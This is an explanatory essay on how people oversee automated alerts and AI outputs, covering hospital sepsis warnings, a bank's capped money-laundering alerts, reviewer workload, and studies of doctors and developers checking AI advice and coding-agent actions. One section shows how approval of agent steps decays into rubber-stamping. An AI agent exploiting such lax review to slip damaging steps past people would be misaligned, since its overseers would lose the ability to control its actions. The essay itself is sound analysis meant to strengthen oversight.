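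The nurses hand over the tablet at the end of each 12-hour shift, so warnings reach whoever is on duty. Finding the right person to call was harder. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes two early changes. To make sure that patients got the treatments already ordered, the nurse with the tablet had been calling a charge nurse, who was expected to tell the bedside nurse. The team changed this so that the nurse called the bedside nurse directly. It also started using a "first call provider" field in the patient's record to show which doctor was covering.

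During the six-month pilot, the system was available 99.34 percent of the time and down for roughly 29 hours. The data stopped updating once. A nurse looking at a frozen list might conclude that no new patients were at risk, so the screen should show when the data was last updated and warn the nurse if that was too long ago.

Before the launch, 51 percent of the emergency department's sepsis patients received antibiotics, blood cultures and a lactate test within three hours. Almost 9 percent died in hospital. Sendak and colleagues give no figures for the period after the launch. They considered randomising but chose a before-and-after comparison, partly because the small group of trained nurses might have applied what they had learned to patients in the control group.

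#### The treating clinician and TREWS

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System developed at Johns Hopkins, prompts clinicians to evaluate each warning on a page in the patient's record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 53 percent of them within an hour, 73 percent within three hours and 89 percent eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 percent of alerts from the widely used Epic sepsis model in 2023, but it cautions that several differences between the two systems could explain the gap.

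In the TREWS data, an escalation rule that passed alerts to a deputy after one hour would have applied to about 14,800 alerts over the two years. That is roughly four per hospital per day, which one designated nurse could probably handle.

A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues examined whether a fast response to TREWS alerts matters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The review presents this as evidence that an AI alert can improve outcomes. But TREWS had flagged the patients in both groups, so the comparison is between responses to an alert and can't show whether patients did better than they would have without the software.

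No one randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly, either. On an overloaded ward, both the alert and the patient may have to wait, and the patient may do worse for many reasons besides the unanswered alert. Clinicians may also respond faster when the signs of sepsis are obvious, and those patients would probably have been treated early anyway. The result is a good reason to test a timer for unanswered alerts, but it doesn't prove that a timer would save lives.

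#### Emergency nurses and COMPOSER

At UC San Diego, COMPOSER's warning appears when an emergency nurse opens the patient's chart. The designers chose nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may be looking after 15 to 20 patients and miss the message. This design also gets the warning to someone on duty, since a person who opens a chart is almost certainly at work. However, nobody gets the warning until a nurse opens the chart.

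The nurse can answer that they don't suspect an infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last option for about 55 percent of alerts and closed about 6 percent without an answer. There were 235 alerts a month, an average of fewer than two per nurse.

If the nurse promises to notify the doctor, COMPOSER suppresses further warnings about that patient for 12 hours. This avoids repeated warnings when the nurse follows through, but a nurse who is called away before contacting the doctor, like the distracted summariser in London, would get no reminder for the rest of a typical shift. A safer design would silence the warning briefly and extend the pause once the doctor replies.

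*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before COMPOSER's launch in December 2022 with 1,152 from the five months after it. In-hospital mortality was 9.5 percent after the launch, while a statistical model predicted 11.4 percent without COMPOSER. This is an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 fewer deaths. After the launch, 53.4 percent of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with a predicted 48.4 percent without COMPOSER.

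More than half of the estimated 1.9-point reduction in deaths depends on that prediction, because observed mortality before the launch was 10.3 percent, only 0.8 points higher than afterwards. Adjusting for factors such as season and patients' other illnesses is sensible, since sepsis deaths tend to rise in winter and the period after the launch ran from December to April. But accepting the full reduction means trusting the adjustment. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one serving mainly disadvantaged patients.

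Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify the doctor. The warning could plausibly save lives this way, but nurses presumably made this choice more often for patients who already looked seriously ill. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish cause and effect and call for randomised trials at several hospitals.

### Separating the model from the staffing

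Kaiser introduced a model together with remote nurses, rapid-response nurses without regular patients, and standard procedures. Its study compares hospitals that had this whole package with hospitals that did not yet have it, so it can't isolate what the model contributed.

| What the hospital introduces | Deaths per 100 high-risk patients |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Dedicated nurses only | 17 |
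| AI warnings only | 19 |
| Both | 16 |

Researchers who compared only the first and last rows would find four fewer deaths and might credit the AI, although adding the nurses prevented three of them. If the warnings helped only when a dedicated nurse could respond, the figure in the third row would also be 20, and a hospital that bought just the software would gain nothing. Researchers would have to randomly assign wards among all four arrangements to tell these possibilities apart.

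An older British study suggests that quick delivery may help even without an advanced model. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested a system that sent abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid-response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (about 8.1 percent) before the change to 147 among 2,263 (about 6.5 percent) afterwards. This was also a before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the improvement.

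The objection about staffing applies less to the San Diego study, because existing emergency nurses received the warnings. But the hospital also spent about six months preparing, with training sessions and surveys, and gave nurses frequent feedback after the launch. Some of the benefit may have come from staff paying more attention to sepsis, and five months is too short to tell whether that would last.

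Randomised trials avoid many of these problems, but their results are more modest. Escobar and colleagues describe one by Kollef and colleagues in which patients had shorter hospital stays when clinicians saw deterioration alerts, but the alerts did not reduce deaths or admissions to intensive care. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it could have missed a moderate effect on deaths.

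A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, includes a trial at one centre in Thailand that randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning sepsis alert or usual care. With the alert, 68 percent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60 percent under usual care. The trial is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment than any of the four American programmes, but it doesn't show that the faster treatment saved lives. Only 3 of the 11 studies in the review measured what happened in real clinical care.

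### Duke's newer warning system

Duke is now extending a second system, which warns of deterioration in general, across its hospitals. According to an April 2026 update by the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helps develop such tools there, the system went live at Duke University Hospital in May 2025 and at Duke Raleigh in January 2026. It covers patients who need closer monitoring than those on an ordinary ward. The warnings go to the response team's charge nurse at Duke University Hospital and to the rounding nurses at Duke Raleigh.

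At Duke Raleigh, the nurse reviews the patient's record and then goes to the bedside. If the patient is already deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid-response team. For a less urgent concern, the nurse tells the doctor on first call and the bedside nurse. In both cases the nurse writes a note and puts the patient on the list for visits over the next 24 hours.

After each page, the system sends no more about that patient for six hours. Duke lengthened this pause from four hours with help from its response nurses. By mid-April the system had still sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays at Duke University Hospital, almost three per stay. The pause starts when the page goes out, whether or not anyone has read it, so a missed page could leave a patient without another warning for half of the 12 hours the prediction covers.

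Duke has not yet reported whether the system prevents deaths or transfers to intensive care, but it is working with population health researchers to find out. The leaders of the Raleigh team are comparing the number of pages with the number of notes that nurses write. This could reveal warnings that nobody followed up, but only if they match each note to a page, because a nurse may answer several pages with one visit. If a note is missing, the hospital could also end the pause early and page a deputy.

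## How many outputs a person can handle

A nurse on duty needs time to check each warning and may have many others waiting. If the problem a system detects is rare, most of its alerts will be false even when the system is fairly accurate. The organisation then has to add reviewers or send fewer alerts, and sending fewer leaves some real cases unseen. US Bank's decision to cap its alerts and hide the cap from its regulator contributed to a $528 million penalty.

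### Why rare events make most alerts false

Suppose a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2 percent) have a dangerous condition. Its system catches 80 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 980. Staff get 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and the system misses 4 patients. Only 14 percent of the 114 alerts are true, and reviewing them all at five minutes each takes 9.5 hours.

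The share of cases that really have the condition is called the base rate. If b is the base rate, c the share of real cases the system catches and f the share of other cases it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are true = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

Catching more of the real cases hardly changes the share of alerts that are true. If the system caught all 20 patients, that share would be 17 percent. Halving the false alerts, from 10 to 5 percent of patients without the condition, would raise it to 25 percent and cut the review time to about 5.4 hours. The base rate matters even more. On a ward where 20 percent of patients have the condition, two-thirds of the original system's alerts would be true. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system will work as well on its general wards as in a specialist unit.

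### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. Hundreds of hospitals used its first sepsis model, released in 2018, before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 evaluation of nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in almost one in five stays, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. Even if staff responded only to the first alert about each patient, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

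If staff re-evaluated patients at every alert, they would have to see 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. That is a fair point, but a higher threshold would also have missed more sepsis patients than the two-thirds missed at the threshold the researchers used.

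Epic and the Michigan team also measured accuracy differently. Epic counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted, since a warning is of little use by then. The standard measure is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, while the Michigan team found 63 percent. Other outside tests of the first model gave AUCs of 47 to 83 percent, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

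Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUC was 82 to 92 percent, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the first version at the same sites. The table shows the results when each site's threshold is set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

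| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Other visits wrongly flagged | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The model wrongly flagged visits without sepsis at only a third of the rate at MetroHealth that it did at Oregon. Yet a smaller share of its flags at MetroHealth were correct, because the base rate of sepsis there was less than a third of Oregon's. At Michigan, the share of correct flags was about the same as the 12 percent in the 2021 study, but the new version caught 60 percent of sepsis cases instead of a third. This is an improvement, though the comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

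The workload is still heavy. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to review or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts about a patient for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Hospitals also can't copy each other's thresholds, because the score that caught 60 percent of cases on the model's 100-point scale was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The study didn't measure whether the new version saves lives.

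### When alerts arrive faster than people clear them

Suppose the hypothetical hospital gets its 114 alerts every day and has one reviewer, who clears 90 in a 7.5-hour day. The backlog grows by 24 alerts a day. After 20 days it has reached 480, and a new alert waits more than five days for review. As long as alerts arrive faster than the reviewer clears them, the backlog grows without limit.

Long waits can begin even before the reviewer falls behind, because alerts don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from an alert's arrival to its decision:

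average time = 1 ÷ (alerts the reviewer can clear per hour − alerts arriving per hour)

A reviewer who needs five minutes per alert on average can clear 12 an hour. If 6 arrive each hour, the average time from alert to decision is 10 minutes. At 10.8 an hour, or 90 percent of capacity, it is 50 minutes, and at 11.4 it is 100 minutes. A hospital that wants a decision within half an hour has to leave its reviewer idle for part of the shift, which a manager may see as waste. It also has to plan for the busiest hours. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's alerts were most frequent just after patients arrived.

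After the Milford Haven explosion, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. For a nurse with other duties, that number can be very low. If she can spare 15 minutes an hour and each alert takes five minutes to review, she can review three an hour, and fewer if they arrive in bursts.

*Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues, 2011) reports on 2009 focus groups with clinicians at two veterans' facilities, whose alerts came from ordinary record software, not AI. One clinician reported 60 to 70 alerts a day at two to three minutes each, or 2 to 3.5 hours, with no time set aside for them. Another counted 150 on a fairly normal day. These individual accounts don't give an average, but participants in every group complained about the workload.

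Many of the alerts were copies. One clinician objected to serving as a backup for surgeons and guessed that the workload would halve if every department handled its own alerts. Others wanted the software to combine several abnormal results for one patient into a single alert. Some asked for features that already existed, and one, after eight years at the organisation, had only just learned to sort alerts by patient. Better training and fewer copies would cost much less than new reviewers, and neither would hide a real case from the person who has to act on it.

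Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully after many unhelpful alerts. The override rate, the share of alerts that staff reject, is a poor measure of it. In the example with 114 alerts, 98 are false, so a perfect reviewer would reject 86 percent. Suppose two reviewers each reject 100 alerts, an override rate of 88 percent. If the first works carefully, they might reject all 98 false alerts and only 2 of the 16 true ones. If the second has stopped reading and rejects alerts at random, they will reject about 14 of the true ones. To distinguish between them, the hospital has to find out how many true alerts each one rejected.

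### US Bank: alerts capped to fit the staff

American banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury. In 2004 US Bank, later the country's fifth largest, began using monitoring software called SearchSpace, which predates today's AI systems. One tool scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer, and fixed rules flagged specific warning signs. Investigators reviewed the alerts and decided which to report. In *U.S. Bancorp* (2018), an agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York that postponed its prosecution, the bank admitted how it had limited those alerts.

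The bank followed the software vendor's advice and set the scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of one for every transaction above a certain risk level. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. It also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators. In June 2013 a report on wire transfers listed over 57,000 customers, some of them possibly duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

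In internal memos, the bank justified the lower cap by saying that investigators would have more time for alerts from the fixed rules, which were more likely to uncover suspicious activity. But it capped some of those alerts too. Staff regularly checked what the bank was missing by reviewing a sample of alerts just below the cut-off. In November 2011 the employee in charge told a superior that, for the four rules they tested, between 30 and 80 percent of these alerts had led to a report to the authorities.

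Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but didn't have enough investigators. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but that claim came from a small sample in which fewer than half did. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the staff shortage, partly because he knew the regulator could ask to see them.

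A new anti-money-laundering officer, who arrived in July 2012, ordered an end to the fixed limit on the scoring tool. In February 2013, staff replaced it with a score threshold chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The threshold appeared to reflect a judgement about risk, but it restricted alerts much as the old limit had. An auditor would have to ask how staff chose the threshold to discover this, because the rule itself would look proper.

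The bank later re-analysed the six months before it began to fix these practices. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 additional reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. If each alert took an hour to investigate, the bank would have needed roughly 24 more investigators, each working 1,000 hours over the six months. That is a large increase on the existing 32, but a small expense for a bank of that size.

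The $528 million penalty also covered the bank's failure to report Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal payday-lending business. A bank investigator had told supervisors that Tucker "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed some of his accounts but filed no report for another two years, so more time for reviewing alerts would not have solved all its problems.

### Ways to reduce the load, and what they cost

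#### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more real cases. The table adds two stricter settings to the example of 1,000 patients, using invented detection rates.

| Setting | True alerts | False alerts | Patients missed | Share of alerts that are true | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% | 9.5 hours |
| Stricter | 12 | 39 | 8 | 24% | 4.3 hours |
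| Strictest | 8 | 10 | 12 | 44% | 1.5 hours |

When reviewers are short of time, they can find more patients with a higher alert threshold. Suppose staff have five hours, enough to review 60 alerts. At the original setting, if they take alerts in no particular order, they get through about half of them and find about 8 of the 16 patients. At the stricter setting, they can review every alert and find 12. With unlimited time, they would find the most patients at the original setting.

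US Bank can be partly defended by the same reasoning, since some limit was unavoidable with only 32 investigators. But the bank decided how many investigators to hire, and it stopped the tests that showed how many more it needed. An organisation that sets a threshold to fit its staff should record that reason, estimate how many cases it will miss, and give the estimate to someone who can approve more staff.

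#### Sorting by severity

Sorting the alerts can be better than raising the threshold. If staff start with the highest scores, they will see the same 51 patients as under the stricter setting and still have time for nine more. But they may never review the cases at the bottom. US Bank's staff sorted wire transfer alerts this way and examined almost none of them.

The order should also reflect how much harm a delay would do. A patient with a 30 percent chance of dying tonight should come before one with a 60 percent chance of a mild infection. An organisation can keep low-ranked cases from waiting forever by moving them up the longer they wait, or by reserving part of each day for those that have waited longest. It should also count the cases that pass their deadline without a review.

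#### Checking unflagged cases

Staff can estimate how many cases the system misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged ones. In the original example, 886 patients had no alert and 4 of them had the condition. Reviewing 50 of the 886 at random would take staff about four hours and give them only a one-in-five chance of finding any of the four. If a random sample of 300 turned up no missed cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent, or almost nine of the 886 patients.

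Samples from just below the threshold, like those at US Bank, usually turn up more missed cases than random samples for the same effort. They are a good way to decide whether to lower the threshold, but they can't reveal cases that the system scored very low. An organisation could take most of its sample from just below the threshold and the rest at random. Sampling matters more for a bank than for a hospital, because many missed patients become visibly ill, while a bank may never learn about laundered money unless it checks.

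### Letting software choose who decides

In a method called learning to defer, an algorithm decides which cases the AI handles alone and which go to each person. It estimates from past decisions how often the AI and each person make mistakes on different kinds of cases. It then looks for the allocation with the lowest total expected cost of mistakes, without giving anyone more cases than they can handle. In symbols, it chooses the allocation that minimises:

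Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1 for every case i, and Σᵢ aᵢⱼ ≤ Bⱼ for every person j

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if decider j gets case i and 0 otherwise, and cᵢⱼ is the expected cost if j decides that case. The first condition gives every case exactly one decider, which may be the AI. The second limits person j to Bⱼ cases.

Suppose two benefits officers have time for one case each and three cases arrive. The table gives invented expected costs in pounds.

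| Case | AI decides | Officer 1 decides | Officer 2 decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The AI is riskiest on case B, so a manager might give B to Officer 1, who is better at it, and then A to Officer 2. With C left to the AI, the total is £45. The best allocation gives A to Officer 1 and B to Officer 2, for a total of £22. Officer 1 is slightly better at B but far better at A, and a rule that handles one case at a time can't take that into account.

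The method needs many past decisions by each person and evidence of which were right. Its estimates also go out of date, because people learn and get tired, and an officer who receives only difficult cases may slow down or make more mistakes. No person reviews the cases that go to the AI, so the organisation still needs to check a sample of them.

The simplest design sends every output to which the AI itself gives a low score to a single group of reviewers. In Yorke's experiment with questions to British prime ministers, the results depended heavily on the set-up. In the standard set-up, the rule would have sent 36 percent of answers to reviewers. Of the remaining answers, 84 percent matched human coders' labels, compared with 70 percent of all answers. If every mismatch counts as a mistake, reviewers would have received about 240 of the roughly 365 mistakes.

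When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the same rule would have sent only about 11 of the 1,200 answers to humans, although roughly 380 were wrong. At five minutes per answer, the reviewers' work would have fallen from 36 hours to less than one, and a manager could easily have taken this as a sign that the AI had improved. Part of the difference may come from how the program extracted the score, but a reviewer who sees only the flagged answers would not notice a fault there either.

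Another rule is to send people only the cases on which several versions of the AI disagree. In Yorke's data, this would have flagged 291 questions. On another 191, all eight versions gave the same label, but it differed from the human coders' label. The human coders may have been wrong about some of these, but under this rule reviewers would have seen none of them. The experiment did not involve reviewers, so it can't show how many mistakes they would have corrected.

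### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and some ask a person to approve steps before taking them. Suppose an agent asks 200 times a day, and one of those steps would do serious damage. Checking them all properly would take 100 minutes at 30 seconds each. A developer who approves everything without looking would be right 99.5 percent of the time, so experience gives them little reason to keep checking.

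For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers rarely watched agents work, and most never chose to read an agent's reasoning while it was working. A few noticed trouble only indirectly, for instance when an agent took unusually long. One said that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

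They put more effort into the stages before and after the agent's work. Beforehand, some listed actions that the agent must never take, agreed a detailed plan with it, or split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Afterwards they reviewed the result, usually with shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although some said this depended on the quality of the tests.
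- They skimmed the changes, or the agent's own summary of them.
- They trusted the agent most where they knew least, such as with an unfamiliar programming library.

The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes the human check where a person is least likely to happen to notice a mistake. One developer felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers. Such agreement is better evidence than agreement between versions of one model, but two agents can still make the same mistake.

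Developers also checked more when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Careful review got harder with repetition, because after each correction developers felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else.

Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately chose developers who use agents heavily, and 12 of the 17 work at Microsoft, as the researchers do. They interviewed them in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks would probably make watching and reviewing harder. The interviews record what developers say they do, not how many harmful actions they let through. To measure that, an employer could insert harmless test actions that a developer ought to reject, as airports do when they test screeners with fake weapons.

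A team that uses agents could apply the same remedies as a hospital with too many alerts. It could block the most dangerous actions outright, let the agent take easily reversible steps without asking, and require approval only for the few steps that could delete data, spend money or affect customers. If that reduced approval requests from 200 a day to five, a developer could spend 20 minutes on each instead of 30 seconds, with no increase in total review time. However, a dangerous step wrongly classed as reversible would go ahead with no human check, so the team would also need to review a sample of the steps it no longer approves.

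## How recipients notice, or miss, a wrong output

A developer who spends 20 minutes on each approval instead of 30 seconds still has to recognise the one step that would do damage. Whether they stop it depends on how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much doubt they need before they override. At a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, staff were less likely to follow risk scores that a software fault had distorted. In several experiments, doctors did worse when given wrong advice, even though they had the evidence to reject it.

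### Checking as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply signal detection theory to how people notice wrong outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). Psychologists use the theory to study judgements based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a test result indicates disease. Here, it assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer overrides an output when suspicion passes a certain level.

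Sensitivity is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which they override. A stern memo from a manager can change a reviewer's criterion overnight, but better sensitivity takes better evidence or more skill. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides and F the share of right outputs that they override by mistake. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas:

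sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z is 0 for 50 percent and about 1 for 84 percent. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to override.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 70 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides 5 percent of the other 990. They correct 7 outputs and change about 50 correct ones to wrong ones. Their d′ is 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17, which makes them fairly perceptive, and their c is 0.56, which makes them reluctant to override. Even so, about 53 decisions end up wrong, compared with 10 if nobody had reviewed the outputs. The table compares this reviewer with three other invented ones.

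| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one described above | 57 | 7 | 50 | 53 |
| Overrides at random | 57 | 1 | 56 | 65 |
| Same sensitivity, stricter criterion | 8 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Better sensitivity (d′ of 3.5), stricter criterion | 13 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, so it is no better a measure of oversight than of alert fatigue. Only the last reviewer leaves fewer wrong decisions than the system would have produced alone. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, review reduces the number of mistakes only when:

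e × H > (1 − e) × F

In this example, a reviewer who catches 70 percent of the errors has to wrongly override less than about 0.7 percent of the correct outputs. This becomes harder as the system's errors become rarer.

But counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. If each wrong output would do 20 times as much harm as a needless override, the first reviewer prevents 140 units of harm and causes 50. An organisation can also reduce the harm from needless overrides by having an override only send the case to a second person. A mistaken override then takes some extra time but doesn't spoil the result.

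#### How a recommendation moves the criterion

Benk and Miller tested whether the way an AI system presents its help changes people's sensitivity or their criterion. They had 290 people in Britain judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants had no AI. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation that was right 70 percent of the time, in some cases with an explanation. Another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

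Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations became more willing to say that a theme was present. This shift in their criterion, the threshold for saying so, was largest for those who also got explanations, at 0.34. If sensitivity stayed the same, a shift of that size would raise the share of absent themes that a person wrongly accepted from 5 percent to about 10 percent. People with tools but no recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as those without AI. They took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling present themes from absent ones, but their knowledge did not affect their criterion.

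Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and want designers to keep people's criteria stable. That goes further than the experiment supports, because participants without AI were very reluctant to say yes, and becoming less reluctant may be an improvement. At a child-protection hotline, saying yes more readily leads to more needless investigations but leaves fewer children in danger. The experiment does show that a manager who tracks only accuracy could miss such a trade-off.

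### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The tool uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

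A fault made some live database queries return zeros in place of real values, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's launch. They excluded cases in which the law required an investigation or one was already open.

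Call workers compensated best for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they referred for investigation almost 60 percent of the cases whose risk was underestimated, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, but to only 15 percent of the rest. This is evidence that the call workers had picked out families who needed help.

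They were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent for investigation 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that should not have had the label, though some of these wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation for reasons that the score did not measure. The researchers found no such clear pattern for overestimated risk below the highest scores.

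#### What the workers could see

Call workers had the caller's own account, which the score left out. They could also check the score against the county's data system, where a family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as zero. They also had experience judging these records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both the additional information and this experience helped, and that people hired after the tool's launch might do less well.

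#### What the study can't settle

A worker can go against a wrong score without noticing that it is wrong. Someone who ignored the scores and relied only on the caller and the records would also appear to correct errors. The workers did not ignore the tool altogether. Among cases that the model, working properly, would have labelled mandatory, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after it. But the data can't show whether a worker thought the score was wrong or gave more weight to something the caller had said.

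The recalculated score is also only the model's estimate of a child's danger. Some of the mismatch came from records that changed after the call, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the zeros. Most of the errors were small. Because they happened by accident, the researchers could not remove the data system or the supervisor's approval to test which mattered.

Workers could also correct individual cases without discovering the fault that caused the errors. The tool showed only a score, not the values used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if they had seen those values, but warn that they might also have trusted the displayed values and stopped opening the original records.

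### Experiments with wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues designed a trial, registered in 2025 as *Trust or Verify?*, to test whether doctors follow ChatGPT's mistakes. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to receive either sound suggestions or ones with serious, deliberate errors. About 70 percent of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

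Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the AI fully protected these doctors. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so some of the gap may come from the help good advice gave rather than the harm bad advice did.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues to which the same caution applies. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

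| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist had the mammogram on screen, but that was not enough to prevent errors. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong.

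#### Mistakes people would have made anyway

To measure how much harm wrong advice does, researchers need to know how people perform without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, made this comparison in 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors in Spain and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed the doctor its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random.

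When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 percent of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestions and 38.8 percent where the doctor could not. Doctors therefore often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, and reporting only the first figure would greatly exaggerate the AI's influence. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

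The assistant was useful overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included a correct one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the AI and 62.3 percent without it. However, the doctors without AI could not look anything up, which favored the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

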